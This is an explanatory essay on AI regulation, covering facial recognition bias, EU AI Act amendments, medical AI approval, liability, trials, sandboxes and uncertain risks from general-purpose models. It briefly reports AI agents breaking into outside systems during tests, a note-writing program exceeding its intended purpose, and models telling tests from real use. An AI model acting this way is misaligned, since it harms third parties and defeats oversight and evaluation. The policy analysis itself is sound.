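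Police have not always been willing to accept even simple fixes for biased systems. A test of Britain's national system for searching police photographs, published in December 2025, found that at one setting it wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to the Guardian, police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match in 2024 to reduce this bias but reversed the change a month later, after forces complained. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which left police with fewer leads.

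The Home Office will offer forces a new program for such searches from 2027, and says it is highly accurate and "without bias". That claim is hard to assess without error rates for each group. Even if it is true, forces could keep using the old program for some time. Grother, who presents NIST's results, lists the use of old algorithms as a risk despite "broad durable gains" in accuracy.

### Whether accuracy removes the case for a ban

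Opponents of bans can point out that many of the known injustices came from mistakes, and that mistakes are becoming rarer. By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States were known to have been wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match, most of them Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail because a facial recognition program returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Better software would have helped, but so would a rule that officers need other evidence before making an arrest. New York's police made 2,878 arrests in their first five years with the technology, and a ban would have made some of those people harder to find.

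Nine is a minimum, because a suspect may never learn that a program suggested their name. Greater accuracy can increase the number of errors by encouraging wider use. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level and the police run 20 times as many searches, the number of mistakes doubles.

The case for banning facial recognition would remain even if it made no mistakes. In a 2018 essay, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called it the perfect tool for oppression. They argued that people depend on being hard to identify in public, and that cheap, automatic identification would gradually take this away. An error-free system could identify everyone at a demonstration, and people who expect that may stay at home. China uses facial recognition to watch the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, and making it more accurate on Uyghur faces would increase the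 persecution even though it would correct the bias.

Even correct matches can burden people who have done nothing wrong. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, London police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. The system had presumably identified the other 79 correctly. People will disagree about whether those stops were justified, and a lower error rate would not resolve that disagreement.

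Accuracy therefore weakens the case for a ban only where that case rests on errors. It is a good argument for letting people unlock phones with their faces, and a fair one for searching for a single suspect when officers must have other evidence. Live scanning of crowds is different because it checks thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Lawmakers could ban only live scanning, but supporters of a complete ban reply that once cameras and databases exist, a small change of policy can extend their use. British experience gives this some support, since the government paid to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition before it had drafted the new law.

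### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, forbids the police to use "real-time" biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or independent authority must normally approve these uses first. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that "real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. Searching recordings later is legal but counts as a high-risk use, which comes with duties.

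The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026. It added two bans, postponed the duties on high-risk systems and let more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2, 2025 | Restricts |
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | July 27, 2026, in its wider form | Makes repair easier |
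| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Restricts some systems and requires repair of others |
| Duties on high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Mostly requires repair |
| Duties on high-risk systems in products, such as lifts | August 2, 2028 | Mostly requires repair |

The first new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system made to produce either, so an app for undressing strangers in photographs is illegal.

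For a general image generator, the same rules work more like an order to repair the product than a ban. The company breaks the law only if forbidden images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training that makes the model refuse. It must also correct misuse that people report. Companies may still develop the ability to generate images, and users break the law only if they deliberately try to make the forbidden material. These bans are more preventive than precautionary in de Sadeleer's sense, because the apps were already widely used and their harm was not in doubt.

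The high-risk duties cover systems that score loan applicants, select job candidates or assess eligibility for welfare. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check the training data for bias, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission says the new timetable will help ensure that standards are in place first.

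The postponement matters more than its length suggests, because the duties do not apply to a system already on sale on the starting date unless its design changes significantly. If the bank's vendor starts selling its scoring system in November 2027, the bank could use it for years without the vendor having to meet the new requirements. Thoroughly repairing a biased design might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties, which gives the vendor a reason not to do it. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on August 2, 2030, so Smart Check would have had until then to comply if Amsterdam had kept it.

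A company can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a listed area, because it poses no significant risk. The company must write down its reasons and register the system, so European regulators will have a list of exempted systems to check, and they can ask to see the assessment. New York employers also decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them, but they need not tell anyone.

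The wider permission to use sensitive data removes an obstacle to correcting bias in AI systems. Auditors who test for ethnic bias usually need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects along with data on religion and health. The Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. Now organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may do so too. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

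They also must not pass the data to anyone else. A newsroom like Lighthouse Reports would probably still have to ask a city to run its tests. The amendment does not require newly covered organisations to look for bias, so it helps those that already want to.

### Precaution or risk management

Writers disagree about whether the AI Act is precautionary. It is by ITIF's broad definition, because companies have duties before anyone proves that their systems cause harm. Vargas and De Gregorio find only traces of precaution in it, mainly in the bans. Kaminski's criticism that risk regulation seldom addresses whether a system should be used at all is consistent with their view.

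The Act's text mostly supports Vargas and De Gregorio. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which suits dangers that people can estimate. A public body that wants to score welfare applicants must first assess the effects on their rights, but nobody has to approve the assessment or agree that the scoring is necessary. Under these rules, Amsterdam's Participation Council could have criticised the assessment but would have had no power to stop the project. Among systems in the listed areas, the Act currently provides for assessment by outside bodies only for biometric ones.

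The postponement is further evidence that the law allows use by default. When the standards were late, lawmakers could have held back new high-risk systems until companies could reliably show that the systems were safe. Instead, they delayed the duties and let the systems go on sale. This may have been sensible, since many of the systems are probably useful and other laws against discrimination still apply. But a precautionary law would not make use the default while serious harm was still in question.

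### Medical devices and updates agreed in advance

Medicine is the main field where AI systems need a regulator's approval. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images of the eye. In its maker's test on 900 patients at ten clinics, the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than a mild form of the disease and 89.5% of the rest.

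If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the program would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also send about 95 people without it to a specialist, so more than half of its referrals would be mistaken. Approval was still reasonable, because an unnecessary eye examination is a minor harm and many diabetics otherwise have no regular examination. As with medicines, the company only has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

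Most AI medical devices reach the American market by an easier route. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. If the earlier device was poorly tested, later ones can reach the market on the basis of that poor test. Europe's simplified procedure for genetically modified foods also used the phrase "substantially equivalent" and had the same weakness.

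Approval also fits software badly because developers want to keep improving it. If each significant change needs a new application, a company may leave a known fault in place. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the intended changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It then doesn't have to apply again for an update that follows the plan.

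Suppose a company makes a program that detects eye disease. It plans to retrain the program for a new camera and promises to release the update only if it still finds at least 87% of diseased eyes in a test. If the regulator approves this plan, the company can release a version that passes, but it has to apply again before adding a different disease. If the test includes only 50 diseased eyes, an update that really finds 80% would pass about one time in ten, while one exactly as good as the original would fail almost half the time. A regulator that approves such a plan without checking the number of patients in the test gives up much of its control over the updates.

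The AI Act has a similar rule, under which a change that the company planned in its first assessment is not a "substantial modification". For AI in medical devices, however, the Act's high-risk duties begin only in August 2028, and the Commission may drop some of them where medical device law already gives equal protection.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required organisations that develop or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The law was action-oriented, since it did not forbid any use. Lawmakers spent the next two years trying to revise it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

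On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the Colorado AI Act before the Act had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights over such decisions. It will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

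Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier law's duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Goodwin attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to postpone its own rules.

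The first law never applied, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced bias or merely produced paperwork. The second relies more on the people a decision affects. That may work for someone who learns that they were refused a flat because of a wrong address. It is less likely to work against bias, since one applicant cannot see how the tool treats thousands of others. Other laws against discrimination remain, but somebody has to find the discrimination before they can use those laws.

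### Liability after harm

Liability leaves a company free to deploy a system and makes it pay if the system injures someone. In principle this suits advocates of both action and precaution, because harmless products need no permission and companies have a reason to make dangerous ones safer. But liability works only if victims discover the harm and can prove its cause.

Suppose a fault in the bank's system costs 100 customers €5,000 each, and the bank could fix it for €200,000. The fix is worth making because the harm totals €500,000. But if only ten customers sue and win, the bank pays €50,000, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper. If 50 customers could win, the bank would pay €250,000 and have a financial reason to fix it.

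The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier to win. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, claimants would have needed less evidence, and courts could have asked for evidence about the system. The courts' power might have mattered more, because victims rarely have the company's records. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Parliament had wanted to go further, calling in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, who would have had to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

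The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive and formally withdrew it that October. According to Baker McKenzie, it cited a lack of agreement. Victims who allege carelessness must now rely on each country's law. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euronews (2025) that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. That is a fair objection to the directive's design, but leaving the matter to national law also produces different rules.

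Calls for a new law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, broke into outside organisations' systems during tests by their developers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, see gaps in existing law. Virkkunen says the AI Act is enough to deal with such agents.

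Her answer may be right about supervision, but it does not provide compensation. Fines that the Commission's AI Office collects under the amended Act go into the EU budget, so a business hacked by an AI agent gets none of the money. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products, now including software, cause injury, property damage or data loss. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Someone refused a loan by a biased system has suffered none of these harms and would have to sue under other laws.

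## Trials, staged release and withdrawal

Liability rules compensate people after a system has harmed them. An organisation can also limit harm in advance by testing a system on few or no people and extending its use only if the results are good. This combines the precautionary and action-oriented approaches, because the system stays restricted while its developers look for faults and correct them.

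| Method | What people can learn | Who is exposed | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Whether the outputs are accurate on real cases | Nobody, apart from the use of their data | Errors exceed a set limit |
| Limited pilot | How staff use the system and what goes wrong | People in one place or period | Harm exceeds a set limit, or the pilot cannot answer its question |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system does better than the existing method | Usually half of the participants | The system's group does clearly worse at a planned check |
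| Regulatory sandbox | How the rules apply to the system, and sometimes how well it works | Nobody in a simulation, real users in a live test | The company cannot reduce a serious risk |
| Staged release | Rarer harms and effects of scale | A growing share of users | Harm at one stage exceeds the limit for starting the next |
| Continued monitoring | Slow harms and changes in performance | Everyone the system affects | Performance falls below the level that justified its use |

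In a shadow test, the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. A bank could run its scoring program this way for three months while loan officers make the decisions. The bank would learn how often the program and the officers disagree, but not how the officers would behave once they saw the scores. To learn that, it would need a pilot, ideally with a comparison group, which Smart Check's pilot lacked. A randomised trial creates a comparison group by choosing at random whose cases the system handles, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

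The fewer people each stage of a staged release includes, the more likely it is to miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 1,000, a release to 300 people has a 26% chance of producing at least one case. If n people use a system and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3/n, because a system with that rate would get through n users without serious harm about 5% of the time. After 300 users without serious harm, the rate could still be about one in 100, and after 3,000, about one in 1,000.

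A bank that went straight from 300 applicants to a million could therefore harm 10,000 people. If it made each stage ten times as large as the last and stopped at the first serious harm, it could expect at most about 30 victims in the next stage, whatever the size n of the previous one (3/n × 10n). This protection depends on early users resembling later ones, and on harm appearing and being noticed before the next stage begins.

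### A trial of breast cancer screening

Swedish researchers tested AI for breast cancer screening in a randomised trial before hospitals adopted it widely. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which is difficult to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In the trial, a program called Transpara scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the program also marked suspicious areas on riskier examinations. The radiologists still decided which women to call back.

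*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, and those without it detected 73.8%. Both groups cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the rate of false alarms was no higher with AI.

The trial mainly measured how many cancers appeared between screenings, since these are often more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an increase of at most 20% because AI would save work. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that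 it prevented late diagnoses.

A blanket ban on AI in screening would have been a needless and harmful restriction. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so a ban would mean about 140 fewer cancers found at screening for every 100,000 women. In Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. This suggests that a ban would also mean about 92,000 more readings for every 100,000 women.

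The benefit to patients is probably smaller than one would expect from the figure of 140 cancers. In the earlier analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ (they had not spread into surrounding tissue). Some of these would never have caused illness, so treating them would do harm without benefit.

Restricting AI to trials was still reasonable in 2021, when the researchers knew of no earlier randomised trial. Hospitals had used an older kind of software to mark suspicious areas, and it increased false positives and costs so much that, according to Lång and colleagues, its use could not be justified. But almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results, and women outside the trial went without any benefit in the meantime.

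The researchers told women about the trial in their invitations, and only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out. Those who opted out still received ordinary screening. People who apply for welfare or a loan can rarely opt out and still be assessed in the ordinary way.

The trial took place at one centre with one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists, so hospitals elsewhere may get different results. The improvement in detection was consistent across ages and breast densities. But the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use the trial to check for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in American health care.

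### A stopping rule with numbers

The researchers wrote a stopping rule before they had any results. Radiologists in the region normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women had enrolled, half of them in the AI group, the researchers would count the cancers found. They could halt the trial if AI-supported screening had found 3 or fewer per 1,000, which in a group of 40,000 would be at most 120 cancers instead of the expected 200. The count in September 2022 was 244 with AI and 203 without it, so the trial continued.

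This rule specified what to count, when to count it and which result was unacceptable, so nobody could move the limit after seeing the data. But the limit was low. If AI had caused radiologists to miss a fifth of the cancers they normally find, the expected count would have been 160, and the chance of a count of 120 or lower would have been less than one in 1,000. The final comparison of cancers diagnosed between screenings was better suited to detecting a loss of that size, but it came after all the women had taken part.

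The check also came late, when three quarters of the eventual participants had already enrolled. An additional check after 20,000 women, with the same limit, would have had about an even chance of stopping a system that found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It would have wrongly stopped a system that found the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 in only about 2 of every 1,000 trials. As another source of early warning, the researchers monitored the share of women whom radiologists called back. A fall below the 2.1% recorded before the trial could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

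### The AI Airlock

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency chose five companies from 40 applications, and four completed the pilot. They tested their products in expert workshops, on computers and in hospitals, where staff did not use the outputs to make decisions about patients.

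The company AutoMedica tested its program, which looks up official clinical guidelines and bases its answers on them. None of its answers to 436 medical questions contained invented content, compared with 23 from a model without this feature. With only 436 questions, however, the program's true rate of such errors could still be about one in 145.

Another company, Newton's Tree, tested a tool that continuously monitors medical AI in use. It reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one of them relied too heavily on the AI, partly because they were tired, hurried or distracted. Testing only the AI's accuracy would not have revealed this.

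The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives results from a shadow test of TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes notes for doctors. A safeguard that removes invented content worked as well in practice as it had in offline tests. A second safeguard, against users who try to manipulate the program, had worked offline but made no significant difference in practice because real users were not trying to do this.

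The shadow test also showed that TORTUS went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. A program meant only to write notes might, for example, start to suggest diagnoses, for which a regulator would want different evidence. The safeguard against manipulation made no clear difference, so other safeguards presumably lowered the rate.

Doctors are supposed to catch such errors by checking the notes. But participants in the Airlock's workshops thought doctors would check less carefully as they came to trust an accurate program. The MHRA therefore advises companies to treat human review as a safeguard that can weaken over time. A hospital could look for signs of this by tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much of it they change. Both could also fall because the notes had improved, so the hospital would need to insert known errors,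 or have a second doctor reread a sample, to find out which had happened.

The Airlock has produced useful evidence at little risk to patients, but so far it has helped the regulator write better guidance more than it has helped hospitals choose products. With seven places for 51 applicants, it cannot check every product that companies want to sell. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

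### Sandboxes in the EU

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. In August 2025, only Spain had one running, according to a count cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Spain's sandbox was testing 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience for guidance it published that December. Five other countries were setting up sandboxes, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The count depends partly on what qualifies, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025.

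EU countries originally had until August 2026 to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI. They now have until August 2, 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service has since updated. On December 4, 2026, The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that EU countries had agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, in the form of a recommendation. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) calls the proposal behind the recommendation a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

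A company in an AI Act sandbox does not risk fines under the Act if it follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to other people. This is sensible because the company can admit faults to the regulator while injured people keep their right to sue. Unlike the Airlock's tests, an EU sandbox can include trials that affect real people, so the agreed plan needs a stopping rule. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the country with the least strict sandbox.

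Supporters often cite the UK's sandbox for financial companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed the sandbox's tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The first figure probably overstates the sandbox's effect on investment, because companies that pass a regulator's tests were likely stronger to begin with. Neither figure measures whether customers were safer.

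### Whether failed systems are withdrawn

A trial protects people only if someone withdraws the system when it fails. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies, or in a few cases companies, had cancelled, paused or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use, nine had been piloted or tested, and three were still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use.

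The reasons overlapped. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions, protests or criticism from civil society to 26, critical news coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to only 13. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical news coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. So public bodies do withdraw failed systems, but often only after someone outside the project has examined them.

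Withdrawal can take years. Michigan used a program called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to detect unemployment fraud, and the Los Angeles police used PredPol, a crime prediction program, from 2009 to 2020.

Nobody can calculate from the 61 cases how often failed systems stay in use, because most governments keep no list of their systems. Redden and colleagues found the cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. This method easily misses a council that quietly drops a program after a disappointing pilot, so the study probably overstates the importance of publicity and understates how often pilots lead to withdrawal.

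Johnson and colleagues studied 40 cases and identify six phases of a campaign against an algorithm: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In the bank's case, residents would notice that the bank was refusing reliable payers, work out why, publicise what they found and negotiate with the bank, which would then decide whether to end the system. Campaigners can return to earlier phases. For example, if the bank replied that income explained the refusals, the residents would have to go back to diagnosis and compare applicants with similar incomes.

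Johnson and colleagues also find that success depends on both the technology and the organisation around it. A monitoring plan can make the early phases much shorter. If the bank published its error rates by district every month, residents would not have to campaign to discover the problem.

### What makes withdrawal hard

An organisation may be unable to withdraw a system even after deciding to, because people have come to depend on the savings that made it attractive. Suppose a country screens a million women a year and adopts the Swedish method. If it later had to withdraw the program, it would need about 920,000 more readings a year. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, that is the work of about ten radiologists who do nothing else. They would be hard to find if hospitals had trained fewer radiologists in the meantime.

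Those who remained might also have lost some of their skill, a risk that MHRA mentions. In the Swedish trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone, and they had gained that experience largely without AI. Hospitals could have radiologists read a random sample of mammograms each month without the program, which would preserve their skills and show whether the program was still an improvement.

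The cost of ending a contract early can keep a failed system in use. If a city signs a five-year contract at €300,000 a year and finds a serious fault after two years, it may still owe €900,000 even if it stops using the program. Officials who would have to explain that bill have a reason to play down the fault. A clause that lets the city leave if the program fails a specified test would remove this reason, but the city has to negotiate it before signing.

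Some harm appears only after an organisation has come to depend on the system. Counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings took at least two years of follow-up, and developers can release several versions of a program in that time. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated programs on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. These comparisons would quickly reveal a loss of accuracy, but not a change in how radiologists respond to the program.

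A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, so publishing them should be the last stage of a release. The developer can first offer the model online, monitor how people use it, and only then publish the weights.

### Money deposited before marketing

If withdrawal may fail or come too late, a regulator can at least make sure money is available for victims. In *Fostering the Common Good*, Voeneky and Schmidt (2022) propose that companies pay a financial guarantee into a fund before they sell a high-risk AI product. The amount would be proportionate to the risk, much as regulators require banks to hold capital against losses. Independent experts would assess the risk and collect data on the product's effects in use.

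The guarantee would supplement approval and liability, because both can fail. Companies can evade approval rules, as carmakers did when they cheated on diesel emissions tests. A company that is liable for harm may go bankrupt before paying the victims.

Suppose a vendor with €100,000 in assets sells a lending system that costs 100 people €5,000 each. Even if every victim won in court, together they would recover at most a fifth of their €500,000 in losses. A deposit of €500,000 would cover all of them. If the system proved harmless and the vendor got its deposit back, it would lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere, or €30,000 a year at 6%.

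A large bank would hardly notice that cost, but a start-up might be unable to raise the deposit, so the rule could protect established companies from competition. Insurance or a smaller deposit during a limited trial would help. The experts could also encourage companies to test their products by reducing the deposit after good results. This incentive would be modest, because halving the deposit would save the vendor only €15,000 a year, much less than the cost of a large randomised trial.

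The experts would also have to set the amount before anyone had used the product, when they know least about the harm. They could estimate the amount reasonably well for a lending system that resembles earlier ones, but not for a product with new uses. The fund would not help people who never learn that a system harmed them, unless the experts' data identified them. For some harms, such as a failure that spreads through the whole financial system, no company could deposit enough.

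## General-purpose models and uncertain severe harm

General-purpose models are AI models with many uses, such as the large language models behind chatbots. No deposit could cover the worst harms that people fear from them. Researchers worry that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, carry out huge cyberattacks, or act against its developers' wishes without anyone being able to stop it. No model has yet caused such a catastrophe, which makes it harder to repair the models and to decide when to restrict them.

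Auditors of a lending system can count wrongful refusals, but auditors of general-purpose models have no catastrophes to count. That absence is weak evidence of safety. People have used chatbots widely for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% in each of those years, there would still have been about a 6% chance of seeing none. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, because the models of 2022 could do much less. Testers therefore measure capabilities, such as whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Capability is only a loose proxy for harm, since a model that could help a terrorist may never be used by one.

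A general-purpose model also has no single use to ban. Making biological weapons is already illegal almost everywhere, and a question about how a virus spreads may come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. A restriction on the model itself affects everyone who uses it, so a needless one does far more harm than needlessly switching off a bank's loan-scoring system. The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions mostly concern particular uses, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release.

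Evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year study, the newest models can handle tasks three to eight times as complex as the studied models can.

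### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Its second edition (February 2026) says that AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

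Better tests would ease the dilemma, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be because, according to the same edition, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Auditors of lending systems do not have this problem, since those systems cannot tell when they are being tested.

The first edition, from January 2025, mentioned two partial solutions. One is an early warning system, in which developers or governments agree in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. An early warning system lets development continue until a warning appears, so it fails if the tests miss the danger. Requiring evidence of safety puts the burden of proof on developers, and there may be no known way to meet it.

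The dilemma is less severe for some measures than for others. If a government makes companies report dangerous incidents and the danger turns out not to exist, the companies have wasted some staff time. If it forbids them to train larger models, patients may wait years for drugs that those models would have helped discover. Officials can therefore reasonably require reports on much less evidence than they would need to stop development.

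### How much evidence to demand first

Druzin and colleagues make the most demanding case for acting before the evidence is complete. They argue that experts generally accept some chance of human extinction from AI, that extinction would be irreversible, and that the precautionary principle does not let states use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. They also cite the right to life in international human rights law, which can require a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them, and conclude that states must regulate the development of AI.

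The first step is the weak one, because a chance above zero is a very low threshold and European courts have refused to let states restrict a product because of purely hypothetical risks. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers who work on language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. But the respondents judged only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and their answers are opinions rather than measurements. Even if the duty exists, it does not determine what a state must do, so a government that paid for more safety tests could argue that it had complied.

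Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a more modest argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but object to a standard of proof for regulation so high that some risks never meet it. The available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies choose much of what the public learns about their models. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

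That history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research into its own product. But by 1965 scientists had already linked smoking to many deaths, so the history is not evidence that AI is as dangerous as tobacco. Casper and colleagues' proposals do not depend on the comparison. They list 15 aims for regulation that would produce evidence, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting employees who report dangers.

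In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, making companies publish more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They would judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with it than without it. For example, removing instructions for a poison from a chatbot's answers achieves little if a search engine gives the same instructions.

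The two papers agree on most of the practical measures and differ more in emphasis. Casper and colleagues worry about officials who never find the evidence sufficient, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules made without evidence. Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but it has to include the effort a model saves as well as the information it provides. A chatbot's instructions may already be in a library, but it can also spot the mistake that made an experiment fail.

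### Resilience and quick reaction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting most of the protection outside the model. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience means preparing society to limit damage, whatever its source. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and browser warnings are better places to stop phishing.

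They also argue that restrictions on who may have powerful models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Resilience also protects against misuse of models that can't be recalled because their developers have published the weights. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen for dangerous sequences whether the customer learned about them from a chatbot or a textbook.

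However, defences take time to build, and the case for relying on them depends on the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A city can install email filters in weeks but may need years to prepare its hospitals for an engineered virus. If capabilities grow faster than defences, temporarily restricting the most dangerous capabilities would give people time to build the defences. Resilience also helps little against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover.

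The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, favours regulating particular applications of AI. Its *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary risk rules were designed for older AI systems and do not suit large language models. This approach is persuasive when a bank uses a language model to judge loan applicants, because a regulator can examine the lending. It leaves a gap when someone uses a general chatbot to plan an attack, because no organisation has set up an application that a regulator could inspect.

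Another option is to watch AI closely and react fast. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), prof serious, the pen name of a chartered engineer, accepts strict rules where engineers have a credible technical reason to expect failure but objects to rules for speculative harms. Such rules could stop the experiments that would reveal whether a danger is real, so the uncertainty would keep justifying them. They could also shape the technology in ways that last after lawmakers repeal them.

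The engineer proposes an observatory that would collect data on how people use a technology, along with reports of harm and near misses. It would send its findings directly to officials who could order changes or restrict a use. This is more cautious than waiting for victims, because officials could act on evidence from tests and near misses. The observatory would also need some early regulation, because companies are unlikely to hand over all the relevant data voluntarily.

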